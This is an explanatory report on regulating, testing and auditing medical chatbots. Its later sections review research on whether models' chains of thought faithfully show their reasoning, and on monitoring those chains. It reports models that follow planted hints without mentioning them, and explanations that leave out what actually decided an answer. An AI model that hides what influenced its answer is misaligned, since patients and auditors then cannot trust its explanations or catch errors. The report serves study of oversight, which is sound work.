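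| Fact extraction from free text | Compare a sample with clinicians' labels | Errors on wording outside the sample |
| Generated wording | Have clinicians or a tested judge rate a sample | Rare unsafe sentences |
| The whole system in use | Observe a sample of patients | Rare harms and unusual patients |

UpDoc's plan for future changes requires a 100% pass rate on its automated tests. That is sensible for dosing rules, but passing every test does not mean that every possible case has been tested. No finite set of tests could cover everything a patient might write in free text.

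### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a builder wants to show that a chatbot gives unsafe advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system that failed exactly 1 time in 1,000 should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

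0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The builder therefore needs 2,995 conversations without a failure. If one fails, the builder needs about 4,740 in total to support the same claim. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the builder would need nearly 30,000 without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble those of real patients. If a team writes 300 scenarios and has a language model reword each one ten times, the team gets 3,000 conversations. But if the chatbot handles all ten versions of a scenario alike, they provide only 300 independent results, which can show a failure rate below 1 in 100 rather than below 1 in 1,000.

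A system can also have a low overall failure rate but perform poorly in crises. If 0.5% of conversations involve a crisis, a random sample of 2,995 conversations will include only about 15 that do, so the builder needs a separate, larger sample of crisis conversations.

The builder made these calculations itself because the FDA hasn't settled what sample sizes it would expect. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies sample size and statistical analysis as the main challenge in clinical confirmation. She also argues that the FDA should first explain how makers should write design requirements for a generative device, since the pass marks depend on them.

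Testing each scenario only once also overstates a chatbot's consistency. Suppose a chatbot always handles 80 of 100 scenarios correctly and gets each of the other 20 right four times in five. With one try at each scenario, it would pass about 96. If it had to be right on all of five independent tries, it would pass only about 87.

A single-try score can estimate a system's average failure rate, but it doesn't show which scenarios the system will handle correctly every time. This matters when many patients describe the same emergency in slightly different words. In a hybrid system, the rules always give the same decision for the same facts, so a team can concentrate its repeated runs on fact extraction and generated wording.

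### What happens when the model changes?

A test result applies to the version tested. In the United States, a maker must submit a new notification if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which specifies kinds of change that the FDA clears in advance.

UpDoc has such a plan, which covers changes to default settings and app design, new insulin products, extra dosing features and new ways of entering data. After any of these changes, the dosing logic must remain deterministic, and data imported from other sources must exactly match manually entered values. The published plan doesn't list replacing a language model. If the app uses one, its maker would have to assess separately whether replacing it would need a new submission.

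The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

Updates are harder to control when another company supplies the model. They could change a health service's chatbot without the service knowing, much as a supplier's upgrade changed Tessa. The FDA asked for advice on how device makers should detect such updates. It also proposed voluntary master files, in which model developers would confidentially describe their training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its submission but would still have to show that the finished device was safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate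 contracts that fix the model version and require advance notice of changes.

After an update, the earlier 2,995 successful conversations no longer support the same claim about the chatbot. If the team reruns only 300 conversations and finds no failures, it can show a failure rate below about 1 in 100 for the new version. Rerunning all 2,995 is better if the developers haven't used them to tune the system. Long conversations are hard to replay because a different answer at the second turn might have led the patient to write something else at the third.

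Frequent updates increase the chance that a bad version will pass. Suppose a team tests a new version every month, and each has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-conversation test, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%.

A hybrid system makes some retesting unnecessary. If only the rules change, the team can replay stored facts through them without calling the model. If only the model changes, the tests of the rules remain valid. The team still has to retest extraction, wording and the complete system.

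### What must the system record?

US device makers must document and approve design changes and report certain harmful events. UpDoc keeps a dated history of glucose readings, doses, meals, symptoms, insulin instructions and changes to the treatment plan. An auditor who also had the dosing rules could use such a history to recompute a dose. The published list of records doesn't include the patient's original words or the version of any language model, and an auditor would need both to check the information extracted from those words.

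The EU AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Makers of these systems must also manage risks, control the quality of training data, provide for human oversight, and test accuracy and robustness under the Act. The systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Makers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A health service may need to keep them longer, because complaints can arrive later, but it must have a legal basis for keeping the health data.

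These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original text sets a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay this to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, it proposed changes to device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the direct high-risk duties. Builders should check the current legal text before relying on either date. A separate duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026.

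Device law already requires monitoring after sale. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and Great Britain introduced stricter monitoring rules in June 2025. The FDA's paper discusses three further methods for generative devices: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

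Clinicians would need to review many conversations to notice a rare failure. If an update raised the failure rate to 5 in 1,000, a monthly sample of 100 conversations would have only a 39% chance of containing at least one failure. A hybrid system's stored facts allow checks that take less work and cover every conversation, such as whether the share of undetermined answers has suddenly risen.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours this. Innolitics is right that tests before sale cannot reveal every rare failure, but monitoring would find failures only after patients had been exposed to them. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such an exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

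### Generative products for mental health

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, the FDA acknowledged that its processes for unchanging devices were hard to apply to fast-changing AI. By then, it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for a mental-health condition. MedTech Dive reports that experts at the meeting also worried about people seeking mental-health support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claim to be therapists.

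The FDA's public list of AI devices is not enough to determine whether this has changed. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because it finds devices mainly through AI-related terms in their public summaries. It planned to look for ways to tag products that contain language models. A product like UpDoc, whose summary mentions only chat and voice, could be hard to identify.

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices in total. If the spokesperson was right, none of the authorised devices was a generative mental-health device. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement, unless the FDA doesn't count a device as generative when the language model only handles the conversation, or the announcement concerned a different version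 from the one in the public documents.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets participating companies offer some generative products to patients without premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. Participation is therefore not evidence that the FDA has found a product safe. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. It also made the clinical reasoning layer that Rollwage and colleagues tested. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) names the other participants as Cadence, Dexcom and SonderMind, and reports criticism that the companies largely define their own safety limits.

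State law may still prevent a product from being offered as therapy. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and that Rhode Island followed in June 2026.

### Do regulators reward explicit rules?

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters gave the FDA conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, asked for clear criteria for placing a product on the two axes but opposed using that placement to assign a legal class automatically. It also wanted the FDA to test specific tasks rather than general "competency", and not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. Groups representing health-care providers argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed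 to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The Chamber's request for task-specific tests would suit hybrid systems, whose builders can state exactly which decisions the rules make. But the FDA's two axes and Europe's Rule 11 both depend on what the product does and the harm it could cause, not on whether it uses explicit rules. The EU AI Act comes closest to a formal exemption, because it doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. A hybrid system doesn't qualify for this exemption because it also contains a language model.

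European regulators have also accepted a product built around a language model. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers clinicians' questions from a collection of medical documents, received a class IIb certificate in 2025. Its users are professionals who can check the answers, so the certificate is weak evidence of how a notified body would treat a chatbot for patients.

Explicit rules probably helped UpDoc get clearance, because its dosing resembled that of an older device closely enough for the company to use the 510(k) route without clinical testing. But we can't tell from one clearance whether the FDA valued the rules themselves or only the resemblance. The requirement to keep dosing deterministic is clearer evidence that the rules themselves mattered, because it makes them a condition of using the change plan.

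If the FDA adopts competency testing, a good enough end-to-end model could qualify on performance alone. A hybrid system's rules would still reduce the work of testing each change. Steptoe expects later applicants to let the model make slightly more of the decision with each new product. For each decision they hand over, they will need evidence from sampled cases, whereas they could have tested a rule completely.

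## Testing whether a chain of thought shows how an answer was reached

When a language model makes a decision itself, its chain of thought helps an auditor predict the next decision only if it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by changing one thing, running the model again and comparing the results, because they can seldom check it by looking inside the model.

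| Test | What the researcher changes | What to expect if the chain is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the chain | A step in the model's reasoning: "20 mg" becomes "10 mg" | The answer changes if it depended on that step |
| Edit the question | A clinical fact: "dizzy" becomes "not dizzy" | The new reasoning takes account of the new fact |
| Remove a cited fact | The words that the model gave as a reason | The answer changes if it depended on that reason |
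| Plant a hint | A suggested answer, added to the question | The reasoning mentions the hint if the hint changed the answer |

### Editing the chain

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by editing both their chains of thought and the questions. They used 200 questions from each of four medical exam question sets. For the chain test, they let a model reason about a question, deleted its final answer, altered the reasoning and had the model continue from the altered text. To alter the reasoning, they cut off the end, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence.

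If the models had relied on the text, these edits should have made them less accurate, but the median change was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher that way. Xu and colleagues call such chains decorative, meaning that the answer doesn't depend on them. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, because a decorative chain could still correctly describe how the model decided, or help a reader check the answer.

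The edits were mild, however, and the models could repair them. A model given a shortened chain still has the question and can rewrite the missing steps. Some of the inserted sentences were about mathematics, which few medical answers depend on. A harder test would reverse a decisive step, for example by changing "this dose exceeds the limit" to "this dose is within the limit", and check whether the advice changed to match.

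A changed answer would not show whether the model had used the missing step either. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may never have written the edited chain itself, so it may be responding to the unusual text rather than to the missing step.

The comparison with no reasoning is also evidence against the "decorative" label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it wrote a chain of thought, so the chain must have changed at least 12% of its answers, unless the different instructions were responsible. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of 95 models across 87 tasks using real clinical text. Asking a model to reason can therefore change its decision, as it did for the judge that Lyu and colleagues allowed to give reasons.

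### Editing the question

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning follows the clinical facts by changing a fact in the question and having the model start again. For a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B generated reasoning that led to the right answer, acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model again wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

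Researchers made 10,615 edits to patient details across 11 openly available models, changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding or reversing a stated severity. After each edit, they checked whether the model's new chain of thought mentioned the new fact and whether its answer had changed.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
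| Chain doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main result is that neither the chain of thought nor the answer reflected 72.9% of the edits. This figure excludes three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the team had stored only their answers. Individual models ranged from 26% to 96%. A word search can miss a paraphrase such as "a longer illness" for "chronic", so the researchers also had a language model score the chains by meaning. This gave 74.3%, which suggests that word matching did not create the result.

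Its meaning is less clear, because a good doctor would usually have kept the same answer too. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer alone therefore proves little, so Xu and colleagues also examined the chains. A careful explanation should reflect that a patient who had a fever no longer has one, but even a careful doctor may leave out an age or sex that doesn't affect the answer.

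A more basic problem with treating the 72.9% as a measure of unfaithfulness is that the chain and the answer agree in those cases, because neither responded to the edit. If Llama in effect read "chronic" as "acute", its chain accurately recorded a misreading. That error would be dangerous in a health chatbot, but a reader could find it by comparing the chain with the question.

The 16.6% is a better warning sign, because the answer changed while the chain never mentioned the new fact. Even in these cases, the edit may have altered other parts of the chain and affected the answer through them. The share was 35.8% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. It ignored fewer edits than most of the models, but its chains often did not show why its answers had changed.

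The clinicians also rated 75 edits that had changed a model's answer, and both judged 10 of the new answers harmful. In one case, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to classify a presentation resembling sepsis as non-urgent.

### Removing a cited fact

Another approach tests the model's stated reasons one at a time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept from the question, asked again and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this test.

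One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini answered that the newborn would have low parathyroid hormone. The answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the jaw and palate findings, but changed when they deleted the vessel. They also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal. The printed case contains neither term, although low parathyroid hormone is one of the answer options, so it is unclear what they deleted for these two.

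The answers might simply have changed because the researchers asked again. When Bolla and colleagues put each unaltered question to the models ten times, the models gave their usual answer between 73% and 96% of the time on average. If a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten, two separate tries will differ at least

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the time, even if nobody deletes anything. A sound test would repeat the unaltered question under the same settings and subtract that rate of change from the rate after a deletion. Bolla and colleagues do not report doing this, so the true share of causal concepts may be below 23.3%.

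Deletions changed the answer for 39.8% of concepts when the original answer was wrong, but for only 21.2% when it was right. The researchers suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and generate the justification afterwards. Chance variation could also explain the difference, because models give less consistent answers to hard questions, so any disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. It could also explain why deletions mattered less for models and questions with more consistent answers.

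In the same study, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only about 9%. Different wording for the same idea may account for some of the gap. Still, a builder who uses a second model to confirm the first model's answer should not assume that the two agree for the same reasons.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on three closed models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of 100 exam questions, the model wrote up to five reasoning steps and copied the phrase from the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. Blacking out the supporting phrase changed the answer for about 10% of the steps, and accuracy fell by only one to five points.

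Deletions also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because each model originally gave only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

### When two clues each suffice

A low score in these tests can also come from a model that used every reason it gave. Suppose the patient with the four tablets adds that they were 5 mg amlodipine. The model recommends urgent help and cites two reasons, the 20 mg dose and the dizziness. Suppose also that it really follows the condition

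urgent = (dose above the limit) ∨ dizziness.

| Facts left in the message | Advice |
|---|---|
| Dose and dizziness | Urgent |
| Dose only | Urgent |
| Dizziness only | Urgent |
| Neither | Not urgent |

Deleting either fact doesn't change the answer, because the other is enough. The test therefore counts neither reason as causal and scores the explanation 0%, although the model used both. A written rule with the same condition would also score 0%, even though anyone could read what it does. A model that sent every patient to urgent care and invented its reasons would get the same score.

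Deleting both facts together separates these cases, because the model that used them stops recommending urgent help and the indiscriminate one does not. The number of tests grows quickly, since five cited facts can be deleted in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their score, and Afolabi and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound on causal influence. Exam questions make the problem worse because they often supply several clues to the same diagnosis.

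Models can also have more than one internal way to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has memorised the result. The written step may be true and useful to a reader without having been necessary for the model to reach the answer.

### Planting a hint

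Planting a hint in a question lets a researcher know what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to questions that the models had already answered without help. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the suggested option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others, so mentioning it did not protect Claude from error. The researchers used text patterns to find mentions and could have missed subtle ones. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

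This is the strongest of the four tests for showing that an explanation left something out. If a model answers A without the hint and B with it on question after question, chance is an unlikely explanation. A patient could unintentionally give a similar hint by writing "my sister says it's fine to take tonight's tablet too". An auditor who read only the model's medical arguments would not learn that the sister's opinion had decided the answer.

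The result still depends on the kind of hint. Models learn to follow instructions, and a line that states the correct answer resembles an instruction. Afolabi and colleagues tried a less direct cue, showing the models three sample questions whose right answer was always B, and this had hardly any effect on how often the models chose B. Xu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39% when they shuffled the answer options. A builder should therefore test how the model responds to the influences that the service's patients are likely to introduce.

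### Exam questions, older models and hidden chains

All three medical studies used exam-style questions with a fixed set of answers. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and it also used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive, but a builder will find little evidence about faithfulness in open conversations with patients.

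This matters because a model may recognise the right option without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Bolla and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, deletions changed the answer for 3.5% of concepts on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. However, only 23 questions counted as hard, and less stable answers on those questions could explain part of the difference. A conversation that requires the model to combine a drug, a strength, a missed period and a symptom might depend more on written reasoning than an exam question does.

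The models tested are also a poor match for those a service would use now. The 11 open models behind the 72.9% figure have at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested were leading products in 2025, but newer ones have replaced them. Newer models might score better or worse, so a builder would have to repeat the tests on the model in use.

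The chain itself may be unavailable, because many suppliers don't release it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their reasoning, and Google shows full reasoning in one of its consoles but not through its API. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API returned summaries for the Claude 4.5 models, while four other models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, returned raw chains. However, *Beyond Training* lists a setting that returns Anthropic's raw chains.

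*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an auditor might see: the model's internal activity, the raw chain, a processed version of the chain, and the explanation shown to users. A summary may leave out hesitation and reversals, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Afolabi and colleagues tested explanations they requested from the models, so their results provide little evidence about the hidden chains. A service that needs raw chains can run an open model itself.

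### A chain can carry an influence it doesn't mention

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute the usual conclusion from hint tests, that a chain of thought is unfaithful if the answer follows a hint the chain does not mention. They gave models hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and at least 80% of the chains from three small models were unfaithful by this standard. They argue that any readable account of a model's computation must leave things out, and that a chain can influence the decision without naming the hint.

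They also tested the same chains by replacing each one entirely with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases, the chain had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

To separate the hint's two possible routes, they measured how likely the model was to give the hinted answer under different combinations of question and chain. Let p(x, c) be that probability for question x and chain c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the chain that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over the questions,

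direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the chain it produced is kept. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 with the original chain and no hint. If the hint alone raises this to 0.30 and the altered chain alone raises it to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. In the experiments with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, which means the hint changed what the models wrote and that text changed their answers.

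They also found that models mention a hint more often if they get more chances. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. That sounds reassuring, but a single chain needs to mention the hint only about 13% of the time to produce this figure, if the rate is the same for every question:

1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.90.

A patient receives one reply, so the auditor has only the one chain of thought behind it. Extra chances also hardly helped the small models when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question.

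The study used a language model to find mentions of the hint, but the model found only 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of the tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. They also repeated parts of the study on two larger models, with broadly similar but less uniform results.

Their evidence shows that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still affect the answer. Such a chain can meet one of the conditions set by Barez and colleagues, that the answer depends on the reasoning, but fail another, that the chain discloses every critical influence. An auditor needs both conditions to hold to predict what the model will tell the next patient.

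### Reading chains to spot danger

A chain of thought that doesn't fully explain any one answer can still help someone watching for danger if it contains warning signs often enough. One such sign is a remark that the user wants reassurance, so the model will leave out the risk. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues for this kind of monitoring, partly because models have to write out intermediate steps to do difficult tasks, so a harmful plan that takes several steps is likely to appear in the text. The argument is weaker for a short piece of bad advice, which a model can produce without planning.

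OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests how well a second model, the monitor, can explain or predict a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. It uses 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, including a set of health queries. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the model's situation and checked whether the monitor could find out why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which method the model had used to solve a problem, or judge whether the model had cheated.

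In almost every setting, monitors that read the chains did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Asking the model afterwards whether, for example, it had used a hint also helped. Most of that benefit came from the new chain the model wrote before replying rather than from the reply itself, so interviewing a chatbot after an incident is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. OpenAI has since released data and code for the tests and published results for later models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

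These results are good evidence that chains contain information that answers lack. But monitors did very poorly on a test of whether the model was telling users what they wanted to hear, which is one of the failures that matters most in mental health. The health queries also did not test medical diagnosis. Because OpenAI withholds raw chains from customers, a hospital that buys its models cannot monitor them as fully as OpenAI can. Chains may also become less useful over time, because their usefulness depends, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), on five conditions that changes in models could undermine.

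Even a complete chain of thought helps only if the monitor can judge it. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to assess another model's security analyses of computer code. The jury saw the code, the chain, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the main model, the jury's labels were right 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, all three jury members accepted a technical explanation that two human reviewers rejected as wrong. A monitor with too little knowledge of pharmacology could similarly approve a fluent but mistaken account of an overdose.

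Li and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that a chain reflects the model's computation and that a monitor can use it to detect a particular problem. The two can come apart because a monitor can draw on many conversations. Suppose a faulty instruction makes a chatbot understate urgency, and 5% of the affected chains mention that instruction. If the chains are independent, someone who reads 100 of them has a

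1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

chance of finding at least one mention. For a patient who has already received a bad reply, there is only a 5% chance that the chain behind it mentions the instruction, and its absence from that chain would tell the investigator almost nothing.

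## Investigating a bad reply with a rule record and with a chain of thought

Suppose the chatbot asks the dizzy patient for details. The patient answers that the four tablets were amlodipine 2.5 mg, taken only to catch up on missed doses. The chatbot tells them to carry on as usual and take the next tablet at the normal time. That evening the patient faints, and a relative complains to the health service.

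The advice was wrong whatever caused the faint. Although the dose was within the poison-centre limit, the dizziness was reason enough to consider referral. An investigator has to find out why the chatbot disregarded the dizziness and whether it is giving other patients the same advice.

### What the system must have stored

The investigator can use only what the system stored at the time.

| Stored item | Why the investigator needs it |
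|---|---|
| Every message, word for word, with the time | To compare the extracted facts with what the patient wrote |
| The full input to each model call, including instructions and retrieved documents | The model may not have received the whole conversation |
| Versions of the model, prompts, rules and the code that reads the model's output | To rerun the system as it was that day |
| Generation settings, including any random seed | To repeat the model's choice of words as closely as possible |
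| The raw extraction output and the final facts | To tell a misreading by the model from a fault in later processing |
| The rules that fired and the decision | To recompute the decision |
| The draft reply, the results of any checks and the reply sent | To find out whether the wording changed the advice |
| The chain of thought, marked as raw or summarised | To look for causes that the other items don't reveal |

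A model's input may include search results, memory and the output of other programs, as well as the visible conversation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend keeping copies of all of these, since live data can change between the original run and the rerun. If the service replaced its amlodipine leaflet on Tuesday, investigators can't use the new leaflet to explain a reply from Monday.

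The log should also keep the system's failures, because discarding them would leave gaps in the cases that matter most. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a language model to extract facts from 200 prompts, as part of a method for labelling training data. The program could not read the model's output for eight prompts, all of which were harmful and about self-harm. Lyu and Rahmani kept the unreadable outputs instead of filling in default values.

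The rule record also needs a separate entry for each correction. The process engine that Chalkidis and colleagues describe stores when each activity last happened. If a patient gives one tablet strength and then another, the investigator needs both answers and their times to know which answer the rules used.

### Starting from the rule record

Suppose the chatbot is a hybrid system that gives urgent advice under this condition:

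urgent = (tablets × strength > 10 mg) ∨ (symptom ≠ no) ∨ (self-harm ≠ no).

Writing "≠ no" makes the rule fail-closed. The rule record contains four tablets, 2.5 mg, "symptom: no", "self-harm: no" and the decision "routine advice".

The investigator first recomputes the decision. The dose is exactly 10 mg, so it does not exceed the limit, and the other two conditions are also false. The rules therefore give routine advice, which matches the record. This shows that the rule layer worked as written, but not that the facts it used were right.

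The investigator finds the error by comparing the facts with the messages, where the patient wrote that they felt dizzy. The investigator then changes "symptom" to yes, leaves everything else the same and recomputes the decision, which doesn't require running the language model. The decision becomes urgent, so the wrong fact is enough to explain the wrong decision.

The investigator can still only guess why the extractor returned "no". The stored prompt asks whether the patient reports "a symptom caused by the medicine", and this patient never mentioned a cause. To test whether the wording caused the error, the investigator changes it to "a symptom that the medicine could explain" and runs each version 50 times on the stored messages. If the old wording gives "no" 45 times and the new wording once, the wording explains most of the failure. The investigator would still not know why the model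 applied the old wording so literally.

The investigator also checks the reply. "Carry on as usual" is a fair way to phrase routine advice, so the component that words the replies was not at fault.

To find other affected patients, the investigator searches for conversations that contain words such as "dizzy" or "faint" but have "symptom: no" in the record. This search will miss unusual descriptions, so someone should also read a sample of conversations. The team then reruns the corrected extraction on stored conversations and lists every decision that changes. The team still can't be sure how the extractor will handle descriptions that no patient has used yet.

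### Why a rerun may give a different reply

With an end-to-end model, the investigator has no rules to recompute and can only send the same messages again. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program picks one. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same text. In practice the text may still differ, because the rounding in the model's calculations can vary between runs.

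Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. The order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processes together.

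Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Once the runs produced different words, the rest of the text could diverge too.

They tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

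Long chains are harder to reproduce because they offer more chances to diverge. If each token has an independent chance ε of changing, the chance of reproducing a text of L tokens is

(1 − ε)ᴸ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, a 500-token text comes out the same about 61% of the time and a 5,000-token text less than 1% of the time.

Customers of a commercial model cannot control most of what makes its replies vary. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause is the changing load on the supplier's servers. A rerun at night, when fewer people are using the service, could therefore differ from the original. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. The company offers a seed and an identifier called system_fingerprint to help customers track changes, and a health service should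 log both.

A service that runs its own model can reproduce its output exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, but the system lost about 61.5% of its throughput. Another project, LLM-42, enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, which reduces throughput less if there are few such requests.

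A rerun is least likely to reproduce the original reply in doubtful cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model's probabilities for its advice on the dizziness were in that middle range, a rerun could easily give different advice.

The investigator can still estimate how often the fault occurs. If the model gives the bad advice in 6 of 20 reruns, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 52%. The reruns show that the fault will recur, but not what caused the reply the patient received.

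### Starting from the chain of thought

Suppose an end-to-end model wrote the reply and the service stored its raw chain of thought. In the chain, the model adds up the dose correctly, notes that 10 mg is within the usual range, describes mild dizziness as common with blood-pressure medicines, and concludes that the patient needs no help.

This gives the investigator a possible cause within a minute. It is more informative than "symptom: no" because it suggests that the model detected the dizziness but treated it as unimportant. But the investigator can only guess that the sentence about dizziness led to the advice, since the model might have given the same advice without that sentence.

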